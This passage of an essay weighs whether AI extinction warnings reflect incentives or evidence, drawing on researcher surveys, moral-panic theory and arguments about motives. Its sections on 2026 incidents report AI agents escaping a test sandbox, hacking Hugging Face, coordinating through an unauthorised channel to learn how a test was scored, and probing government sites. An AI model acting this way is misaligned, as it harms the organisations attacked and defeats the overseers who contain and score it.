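A prompted question has the opposite weakness, because it can create a worry the respondent didn't already have. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an existential-risk perspective, and argued that asking them this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. Someone who has never considered the matter still has to give a number,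 and may write "5 percent" to mean "probably not".

The survey answers depend on the wording of the questions. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. In the 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines were as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Those questions mean nearly the same thing but the answers are 56 years apart, so the 10 percent figure should not be treated as a measurement.

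### Who didn't reply

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey overstates how worried the field is. Dietterich is one sceptic who did not take part.

Of those who answered, 51 percent gave extinction or something similar a chance of at least 10 percent, or odds of about 1.04 to 1. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true odds would be half that, and the true share would be about 34 percent. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26 percent. So even strong self-selection would leave a large minority of ordinary AI researchers who put the danger at one in ten or higher.

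AI Impacts thinks the distortion is much smaller. In a *FAQ* on its methods, it explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in disgust. Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than people gave a median of 5 percent, the same as the whole group, so committed worriers can't have produced the result.

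That is a good defence against the charge of bias, but if people who have hardly thought about a question give the same number as people who have thought about it a lot, the number may not reflect much thought. AI researchers could be absorbing it from each other and from the news. Grace seems to accept some of this, since she calls the figures rough estimates and says they matter mainly because they show that the field isn't confident of safety.

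Each survey team has its own interests. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind the AI Impacts survey focuses on existential risk. They belong to a centre for responsible innovation, and they conclude that policymakers should have more public dialogue about present harms and speculate less about future ones. Both teams got results their side would have hoped for. Readers can still check the questions, counts and response rates without trusting either team.

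### Inside and outside the labs

The London survey allows a direct comparison between researchers in industry and academics, who have different stakes. Karanam reports that the two groups named existential risk about as often. Industry researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, and more of them picked hype as their greatest worry (7 percent, against 4 percent of academics). If working for a company made people exaggerate the danger, industry researchers should have named existential risk more often than academics and been less likely to give the other two answers.

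The comparison is limited because "industry" covers every firm with a research department, and few of the respondents can have worked at a frontier lab. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably also under-represents the labs' staff, since the labs now publish less at the conferences it samples from. Nobody has asked a random sample of OpenAI or Anthropic employees the same question.

Insiders who speak publicly sound more alarmed than the median outsider. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) includes estimates higher than Hubinger's, such as about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. But these people chose to speak, and Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.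 The evidence supports a weaker claim than Alexander's. Many researchers outside the labs take the danger seriously, but nobody knows whether they are "just as concerned" as those inside.

The outsiders aren't completely disinterested either. A professor of machine learning with no shares in Anthropic still depends on AI mattering for her grants, her students' job prospects and her own importance. A few academics get money from donors who fear extinction. Those academics can't account for the survey result, because only 10.3 percent of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and not all of those work on safety. The wish for one's field to matter is harder to rule out as an explanation. It might lead researchers to believe that AI will be powerful, though not obviously that it will be lethal. In the London survey, researchers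 who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely than others to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 percent against 1 percent), and also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible.

Newer surveys add little. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and a bad hurricane can do that much damage. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent of them found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Most still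 saw the main dangers in how people might use AI. This poll is the only one of these surveys conducted after Coxon's resignation, and its sample is very small.

### Warnings older than the companies

An incentive can't have created a belief that people held before the incentive existed. In 1951 Alan Turing, who had set out the theory of the modern computer, told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that we should expect them, at some stage, to "take control". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that if we use a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. Wiener had already shown that he would make sacrifices for his opinions. In 1947, when the military funded much of American science, he publicly refused to share his work with people designing guided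 missiles.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, published the best-known version in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could beat any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *Will AI kill us all* notes that Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it remained controllable. He began the same paper by saying that human survival depended on building it soon. So at least 60 years ago, someone with nothing to sell both feared such a machine and wanted to build it, the combination that critics find so suspicious in Anthropic.

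Among living executives, Dario Amodei has the best-documented record. Alexander links to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei discusses the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI didn't exist yet, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, then still a non-profit, and worried that labs would neglect safety in an arms race. He said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley's proposal is recognisably an early version of the plan Amodei published in September 2026, which critics called a bid to protect Anthropic's lead.

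Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the proposal by repeatedly asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is Hedley's recollection of a colleague on the other side of an office feud. If it is accurate, Brockman was thinking about money and did not see talk of catastrophe as a way to raise it.

Early concern about AI does not show that incentives have had no effect since. Amodei may have believed in 2013 that superintelligence was dangerous and still have found reasons in 2026 to believe that the danger calls for restrictions on his competitors. A person can form a belief honestly and later keep it because it has made him a billionaire. Younger people also have no such early record. Coxon was about 14 when Amodei talked with Yudkowsky, and many of Coxon's colleagues are not much older. They grew up with the idea, and by the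 time they could act on it, there were well-paid jobs for people who believed it.

These early warnings are also less independent than they look in a list of names. Good knew Turing, Yudkowsky's circle read Good, and Amodei talked to Yudkowsky, so their warnings repeat one argument passed down over 75 years. None of its early authors could check it against a real system. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century. He had no shares, no product and almost no audience, but he was still wrong about the date by at least 25 years.

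## Whether the alarm is out of proportion

I. J. Good had little to gain from his warning and seems to have meant it, but he was wrong about the date. Honest people can be far more frightened than the facts justify. When many people share such a fear, sociologists may call it a moral panic.

Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a study of fights between two groups of British teenagers, the mods and the rockers, at seaside resorts. Newspapers exaggerated the fights, the police made more arrests and the courts handed out harsh sentences. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists five features that Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later proposed for recognising a panic:

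- Concern: some event or behaviour makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people blame a group of villains, or "folk devils".
- Consensus: the reaction is broad and unified.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate the behaviour or the threat it poses.
- Volatility: the alarm appears suddenly and can vanish just as fast.

### What the polls show

Americans are concerned about AI, but the number who fear extinction depends heavily on the question. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a mid-September survey for Politico, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from the end of that month. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

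| Poll | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| ABC News and Washington Post | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

These numbers support headlines like The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A headline saying that two-thirds of Americans don't see a high risk of extinction would also have been accurate. In the October poll, more people saw a high risk of hacking (73 percent), lost jobs (65 percent) and growing inequality (54 percent) than of extinction.

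Hostility is harder to judge. Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. The obvious candidates are the people who run AI companies, whom 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents trust little or not at all. But folk devils have usually been people like teenagers and drug users, who can't easily defend themselves, and they don't normally start the alarm about their own behaviour. AI seems closer to the modern risks, such as nuclear power, that the sociologist Sheldon Ungar distinguishes from moral panics. In his view, as Cavanagh (2007) describes it in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, ordinary people blame powerful institutions for these risks, and the institutions then blame one another.

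There isn't much consensus, at least among officials. In a classic panic, the police, politicians and editors all say the same thing. But President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed them as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web. Polls differ on how much the public divides by party. In the Politico poll, 17 percent on both the left and the right said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that opinions didn't closely follow party. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks very serious. People agree more about what to do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that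 slowed them down.

As for volatility, talk of extinction surged in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026. Yet Quinnipiac found that opinion about AI's effect on daily life had hardly changed since March (53 percent expected more harm than good), despite the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation in between. Fear of extinction may still have jumped, since that question was about daily life. It's too early to know whether that fear will fade, and if it does, the reason could be that people got bored with it rather than that it was groundless.

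Garland also describes a panic that record producers tried hard to provoke. They wanted outrage about the drug Ecstasy at raves because it gave their acid house music free publicity. Critics say AI companies are doing something similar. But the outrage sold records because it came from older people and the buyers were young. Frightening the public would help an AI company in the same way only if the alarm also attracted its corporate customers.

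### Technopanics

In 2013 Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the word to AI. It describes newspapers competing to make the most outlandish claim in the months after ChatGPT appeared, until Time magazine used the words "THE END OF HUMANITY" to promote a June 2023 cover story.

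They say explicitly that the label doesn't mean the technology is harmless. Thierer's definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so it would also cover an intense response to a machine that really was about to kill people.

Critics who think the alarm is out of proportion mostly point to its tone and remedies, such as religious language, references to *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping government control. Some of their examples are extreme. One writer called for a "Butlerian Jihad" against AI, named after a war on thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Bombing a data centre would be appalling unless Yudkowsky is right about what would happen otherwise, in which case it may be reasonable.

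Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also claim that existential risk gets most of the attention while other risks get too little. But Allaham and colleagues found, in a count covering nearly the same period, that fewer than 3 percent of articles about AI mentioned existential risk.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, explains why such panics keep returning. In 1941 an American doctor judged more than half of the children she studied to be badly addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. Adults have since said much the same about television, video games and smartphones. In Orben's cycle, a new technology becomes popular and people worry about what it does to the young. Politicians then ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start almost from scratch, and good evidence takes years. Before they have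 it, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

This cycle fits current worries about children and chatbots very well. It fits fear of extinction badly, because mathematicians and programmers had that fear decades before there was a popular AI product, and some of the most frightened people now build the technology. Radio engineers didn't warn that radio might kill everyone. The cycle is a reason to be suspicious of a familiar kind of complaint, but some new products, such as asbestos, did turn out to be dangerous.

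### Out of proportion to what?

Disproportion decides whether the label fits, and to establish it one has to know how big the threat is. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, or 12 million in a decade. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1 in 700 chance of extinction within a decade amounts to about the same number of expected deaths. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's figure of 10 percent should think that AI deserves nearly 70 times as much worry as road accidents. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million should think it deserves as much as two and a half days of road accidents. (This leaves out future generations, as well as the lives that AI might save.)

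A critic who says that the alarm is out of proportion must already believe that the probability of an AI catastrophe is low. The public needs to hear the critic's reasons for believing this, and calling the alarm a "panic" adds nothing to them.

Goode uses the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s to answer critics who say that nobody can measure whether a fear is out of proportion. The chairman of a state drug commission called the drug more dangerous than the Vietnam War, and newspapers falsely reported that it damaged chromosomes and that six young men on it had stared at the sun until they went blind. Alcohol can also cause hallucinations, and it harms unborn children, but it attracted much less outrage. Goode also points out that his opponents contradict themselves when they say that nobody can compare a fear with a threat and then call the fear of LSD reasonable.

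This is convincing about LSD, because doctors could examine people who had taken it. Nobody can examine people who have lived alongside a superintelligence.

Goode offers some clues for spotting a panic without measuring the threat, including words such as "epidemic" and "unprecedented" and laws that suspend ordinary rights. Both clues were present in March 2020, when there was a real epidemic. A better clue is that the frightening stories keep turning out to be false. A few stories about AI have been false. In 2023 an American colonel described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator, then said he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. But the break-ins of 2026 happened, and the companies responsible admitted them.

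Ungar goes further than Goode's opponents. In Cavanagh's summary, he holds that nobody can call a future risk exaggerated, because there is nothing yet to check. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici*, similarly concludes that science can't determine what a proportionate reaction would be. That seems too strong. In February 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 about a 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and within days new observations had cut this almost to zero. The danger was entirely in the future, but there was an accepted method for calculating it. AI lacks such a method, and probabilities too unreliable to justify the alarm are also too unreliable to show that it is excessive.

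The historian Philip Jenkins spent ten years arguing that various social menaces were overblown. Garland recounts that Jenkins began a book to show the same about child pornography on the internet. But when he looked into how much there was, he concluded that the problem was real and that people had neglected it, which he could not have learned by studying how upset people were.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

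The best-known argument that the alarm is overstated is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can keep under control, and that it will change the world over decades. They don't mean that it is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

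They also argue that AI will spread slowly, because a new method has to become a useful product and organisations then have to rearrange themselves around it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in hospitals, because people demand the most proof there. The survey in which most executives reported no effect on employment is consistent with slow adoption.

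They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very intelligent system can do little harm unless someone lets it act, and companies have good reasons not to hand important decisions to software that hasn't proved itself on smaller ones. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would presumably have failed at many ordinary tasks first. Engineers also have many ways to control systems they don't fully trust, such as limiting what they can access and having other systems monitor them.

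This is a serious argument, and people who fear extinction too often answer it by citing how quickly AI test scores improve, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny. A better answer is that a lab can use its own new model the day it finishes training it. If AI speeds up AI research inside a few companies, slow adoption by hospitals and factories won't hold that research back much. And a system that understood its instructions perfectly but had a different aim might do well on every small task in order to be given a bigger one.

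Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relies on companies being careful when they have a reason to be. OpenAI had strong reason to contain its agents in July 2026 and failed to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was an ordinary security failure that better security would fix.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, called cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks in September 2026, but said he knew of no realistic scenario for actually killing all humans, The Next Web reports. Killing everyone would indeed be very hard, since a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people would leave about 80 million alive, some of them on remote islands. One can reply that nobody in 1900 could have described a nuclear war, so failing to think of a method proves little. But the same reply could be used to defend any fear without giving details,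 so the people who use it should be less confident too. Marcus's doubt is also limited to extinction. If a loss of control left 80 million survivors, most of the people he disagrees with would still have been right.

Yann LeCun doubts that today's systems are heading towards human intelligence. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he called large language models "not a viable path" to it. He has long argued that they don't understand the physical world and can't really plan, and that intelligence doesn't entail a wish to dominate. This last point doesn't address the usual argument, which is that a system would seek power because power is useful for nearly any aim. LeCun could well be right about language models, but that is reassuring only if nobody finds a better path, and his own company is looking for one.

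### Warnings that did not come true

Many warnings about AI have failed, the most famous being the one about GPT-2. Before the 2024 elections, politicians, journalists and AI executives warned that AI-generated fakes might mislead voters on a huge scale. Narayanan and Kapoor later reviewed 78 known cases of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. In half of them, nobody had meant to deceive anyone, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

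Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight in September 2026 that a 10 percent risk of extinction was not unreasonable. In 2016 he had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals are still short of radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would predict his mistake, because he judged what the software could do and paid too little attention to the rest of a radiologist's job.

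The closest precedent comes from biology. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating a dangerous germ. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on strict precautions. Experiments over the following years showed that most of the work was much safer than they had feared, and governments relaxed the rules. The scientists were right to check, but they overestimated the danger, even though they were sincere, understood their field better than anyone and had delayed their own research.

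Such failures are a good reason to discount confident dates and to trust Hinton less about how quickly AI will change the world. They are weaker evidence about whether extinction will happen at all. No warning of human extinction can ever be recorded as correct, because nobody would be left to record it. If the risk of extinction had been 1 percent a year since 2016, humanity would still have had about a 90 percent chance of surviving to 2026.

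### Warnings that did

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues, described ordinary ways AI might go wrong and left extreme scenarios aside. In one, a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In another, it does its task but causes damage that nobody had thought to forbid. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 researchers, predicted that criminals would use AI to automate hacking and imitate people's voices. Both predictions have come true. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after fraudsters used fake video of its executives on a call, and in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations.

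The events of July 2026 closely resemble the problems in the 2016 paper. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and thought it had isolated them. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face. The non-profit METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI realised only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

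At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

The incidents are strong evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their developers didn't intend, including outside the laboratory. They also show that a leading lab can lose track for a week of what its agents are doing. Sceptics can no longer say, as they could before 2026, that such behaviour appears only in artificial experiments.

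These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. As Seymour argues, the agents were doing something close to what OpenAI had set them up to do. METR's explanation suggests that they were trying to get a good result on a test, with no sign of a larger plan. People also stopped them, whereas the argument for extinction depends on systems that people can't stop even after noticing what they are doing, and nothing in 2026 came close to that. It is also hard to say how common such behaviour is, because the labs run enormous numbers of agents and outsiders can't see how many tests end without trouble.

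### What sceptics gain

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that motives can also explain why people dismiss AI risk. A computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, he points out that AI researchers and executives have careers, grants and share options that depend on AI developing without obstruction. If they admitted their work was dangerous, they might face regulation, lawsuits or even a ban. These incentives to play down the risk are at least as plausible as the incentives to exaggerate it on Andrew Ng's list.

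But Yampolskiy overreaches in the same way as the critics of AI warnings. He compares people who doubt the danger with people who deny climate change, although he concedes that nobody can yet test future AI for safety. He also discounts the opinions of most AI researchers because, he argues, building AI is a different skill from making it safe. That would leave the judgement mainly to AI safety researchers, most of whom chose their careers because they thought the danger was real.

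Individual sceptics have more specific incentives. Andreessen, Huang and LeCun all have money at stake. LeCun's company will find it easier to raise funds if investors believe language models are a dead end. Emil Michael dismissed the warnings while the Pentagon was in court against Anthropic, and said the same week that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic's models. Trump wants America to win the AI race, and if he accepted the warnings, he would have to explain to voters why he was racing towards something dangerous.

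Writers can also make a living from debunking. Narayanan and Kapoor called their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which is a more marketable title than a balanced one would be. Marcus has a newsletter whose readers expect him to find fault with the latest model. Thierer and Barkley both work for think tanks that generally oppose heavy regulation of technology. A subtler reward is the pleasure of being the one person in the room who isn't frightened. Garland notices it in people who expose moral panics, whose attitude he calls "an urbane refusal to be taken in".

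Some sceptics don't fit this account. Marcus thinks the industry's products are overrated, but he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and has repeatedly asked Congress to regulate AI, which the industry is unlikely to want.

### Why tobacco companies kept quiet

Other dangerous industries have mostly reassured the public about their products. If alarm were good for sales, they might have tried that instead. In January 1954, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers saying they believed their products were not harmful. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe it was. Yampolskiy mentions both tobacco and oil companies as firms that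 reassured the public against the evidence.

The tobacco companies publicly denied the danger of smoking while worrying about it in private, whereas Amodei gives interviewers his odds of an AI disaster. If Coxon is right that staff at frontier labs are even more frightened in private, the labs are also understating the danger, but they have not kept it secret.

The comparison with tobacco companies is too favorable to the labs, though, because the hazards are different. Cigarettes were already killing the people who bought them, and admitting it would have given every customer a reason to stop. Extinction is a possible harm from future products, and nobody can sue over it. A fairer comparison would look at how labs respond to claims that their current products have hurt people. In 2025 a couple sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had killed himself after long conversations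 with ChatGPT. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use, which is how most companies defend themselves in court. OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements also resembled tobacco industry practice.

Today's tobacco industry is a closer match. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, says that cigarettes are harmful and encourages smokers who won't quit to switch to its heated tobacco products. Like Anthropic, it says that the usual product is dangerous and offers what it describes as a safer one. The warning about cigarettes is true, even though the company makes money from it. Whether the alternative is as safe as the company suggests is a separate question, and it would be unwise to rely on the company's word for the answer.

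## What a motive can and cannot show about an argument

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false only from how someone came to hold it. It would be a genetic fallacy to decide that Philip Morris International's warning about cigarettes must be wrong because the company profits from it. People make the same mistake when they conclude that AI will kill everyone because Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million to be able to say so.

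A critic who commits the genetic fallacy can still be right. A columnist who says that AI is safe because Anthropic wants to sell shares has given a bad argument, but AI may still be safe.

### Ezekiel Bulver and the bank balance

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis complained that people had stopped refuting one another. They assumed that an opponent was wrong and skipped to explaining how he had become so silly. Lewis called this Bulverism, after an imaginary man named Ezekiel Bulver. When Bulver was five, he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man, and Bulver concluded that he didn't need to refute people's arguments.

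Lewis also imagined a man who does his accounts and finds he has a large balance at the bank. A critic may suspect wishful thinking, but studying the man's psychology won't reveal how much money he has. The critic has to check the sums, and a psychological explanation is worth looking for only if they are wrong.

Much of the writing about AI warnings doesn't address whether the warnings are correct. "Doom sells" may explain why a lab talks about danger, but a writer who stops there has usually assumed that the danger isn't real. People who fear AI make the same mistake when they attribute Yann LeCun's lack of alarm to his company's need for investors and ignore his arguments.

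Lewis's example is an easy one, though, because anyone who can add can check a set of accounts. Suppose instead that the man keeps his accounts in a locked drawer and wants you to lend him money based on them. You can't check the sums, so his need for a loan is a good reason to be careful. Claims about AI vary in how easy they are to check, and a speaker's motives matter more when a claim is harder to check.

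### "You warn about it, yet you build it"

Philosophers call an attack on the person who makes an argument an ad hominem. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, examines the circumstantial kind, in which a critic accuses someone of not practising what he preaches. (Others use the term more widely. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, counts a conflict of interest as circumstantial too.)

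In Walton's standard example, a parent who smokes tells her child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child dismisses her argument because she smokes herself. Her smoking gives him reason to question her sincerity, but he commits a fallacy if he concludes that her argument is worthless, because she may have excellent evidence that smoking harms the lungs. She can also explain the inconsistency by saying that nicotine is addictive, in which case her failure to quit supports her advice not to start.

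Cal Newport makes an argument of this kind when he says that labs should stop building AI if they believe their own warnings. Walton offers four questions for testing such arguments, and they apply quite well to Dario Amodei's case.

Walton would first ask whether Amodei's words and actions conflict. He gives the example of a hunter who answers a charge of barbarity by pointing out that his accuser eats beef. The reply has some force, since meat comes from dead animals, but the accuser objected to killing for sport. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan said the two cases would match only if the meat-eater "turns butcher for amusement". Similarly, someone can build AI and consistently think it is dangerous. Building it would conflict with thinking that nobody should build it, but Amodei doesn't say that.

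Walton then asks whether the speaker can explain the conflict away. Amodei's answer, that less careful people would otherwise build AI, may be self-serving, but it isn't a contradiction.

The other two questions are whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic concludes that the speaker is less believable or that his claim is false. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of disaster depends heavily on his credibility, while the claim that AI systems sometimes pursue aims nobody intended doesn't. Even if Newport is right that the labs are behaving badly, it follows at most that people should trust them less, not that their products are safe.

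### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Sometimes the way a person came to believe something does undermine the belief. If a man decides whether to believe in AI risk by flipping a coin, his belief isn't justified, whatever the truth about AI. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

1. Some influence explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That influence doesn't track the truth.
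3. So the person isn't justified in holding the belief.

Kahane's examples of such influences include vanity and self-interest. A doting mother admires whatever her son does, and would admire the opposite if he did that instead. Critics who attribute AI developers' fears to their Manhattan Project self-image similarly claim that the developers would be afraid whatever their models did.

The argument has a modest conclusion, because a belief can lose its justification and still be true. A belief chosen by tossing a coin, for example, could still be correct.

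It is also hard to establish that an influence explains a belief in the strong sense the argument requires. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have arrived at relativity if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. An engineer who began to think about AI risk only because a friend got her a job at Anthropic is in much the same position. The influence has to leave no room for good reasons. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx might then have looked for good reasons, found some, and gone on believing because of them. (He might also have found only excuses, which is a different thing and often feels the same.)

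One way to tell whether a motive is driving someone's fear is to check whether the fear varies with the evidence. Evan Hubinger says the risk from present models is low but worries about much more capable ones. He could be wrong, but his fear does vary with the evidence.

Kahane thinks that debunking matters most when people run out of reasons and fall back on intuition. He has ethics in mind, but the same seems true of forecasting. Someone who reports what a model did in a test can point to the test. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, rather than 3 or 30, is relying largely on a feeling about how several arguments add up, and vanity or fear could easily shift that feeling.

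Debunking arguments can also apply to both sides of a dispute. Kahane's main objection to evolutionary debunking arguments is that philosophers use them against particular moral beliefs when the same reasoning, if it works, would undermine many others. Likewise, if having a career or an investment at stake is enough to discredit a belief about AI, it discredits the beliefs of nearly every expert on both sides.

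### The same kind of explanation for both sides

In his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, the sociologist David Bloor proposed the symmetry principle, which says that the same kinds of cause should explain both true and false beliefs. Historians of science had previously explained true beliefs by the evidence and false ones by ambition, religion or politics. Bloor thought the principle applied to sociologists' own beliefs as well.

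A writer who discusses motives in the AI risk debate has to look for interests and for evidence on both sides. She breaks this rule if she says that Geoffrey Hinton fears AI because he likes attention and Yann LeCun doesn't because he understands the technology, or that LeCun is protecting his company while Hinton is following the evidence.

An obvious objection is that true and false beliefs seem to have different causes. Most people who believe that it is raining believe it because of the rain, and an explanation that left out the rain would be strange. Whether or not the objection holds in general, it doesn't help much with AI, because people don't yet know whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Until they do, they can't sort beliefs about it into true and false and explain each group differently.

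People find the rule hard to keep, partly because they judge personal attacks by which side makes them. Aikin compares them to sports fans, who tend to see the other team commit more fouls than their own. He also describes a 2014 experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology. Those who already had an opinion became more extreme if they also read hostile comments on it. So accusations about motives may make readers surer of their views without telling them anything about the technology.

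### Taking someone's word and checking an argument

*Scientific American* has covered Walton's view that fallacies such as the ad hominem are corruptions of good arguments. For the ad hominem, the good argument is about whom to trust. According to *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, the textbook writers Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair list three cases in which an attack on the person is clearly legitimate: when someone appeals to expert authority, when a person is a candidate for a position of public trust, and when a statement rests on someone's say-so.

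Testimony is a statement that rests on the speaker's word. Jacob Coxon's report that senior staff are more frightened in private than in public is an example, because nobody outside the company heard those conversations. His character and interests bear directly on whether to believe him. An argument gives reasons that other people can examine without trusting the speaker, and its validity doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty.

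When Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, they didn't attribute its premises to any particular critic, because they wanted to know whether the argument worked rather than who believed it.

Motives matter when the public decides whom to trust. If Amodei wants to hold back his competitors, that is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but it matters a great deal to whether he should help write the rules. Andrew Ng prefers to argue about substance, but he writes in The Batch that he also cares about motives because knowing what someone wants helps him predict what that person will do.

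Most real warnings mix testimony with argument. A lab may reason well from its test results while outsiders take the results themselves on trust.

### How much one warning is worth

Aikin says a trustworthy authority must be competent, sincere and fair. Debates about AI warnings are mostly about sincerity, but simple arithmetic shows why competence matters more.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence gives no reason to change the hypothesis's probability. To update that probability, one converts it to odds and multiplies them by the ratio.

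Imagine a lab employee. If the danger is real, there is a 60 percent chance that he comes to believe in it. If it isn't real, there is still a 30 percent chance, because he may make mistakes or enjoy feeling important. When he believes in the danger, he issues a warning 80 percent of the time. When he doesn't, he issues one anyway 40 percent of the time, for the attention. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that he warns is then:

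- If the danger is real: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64
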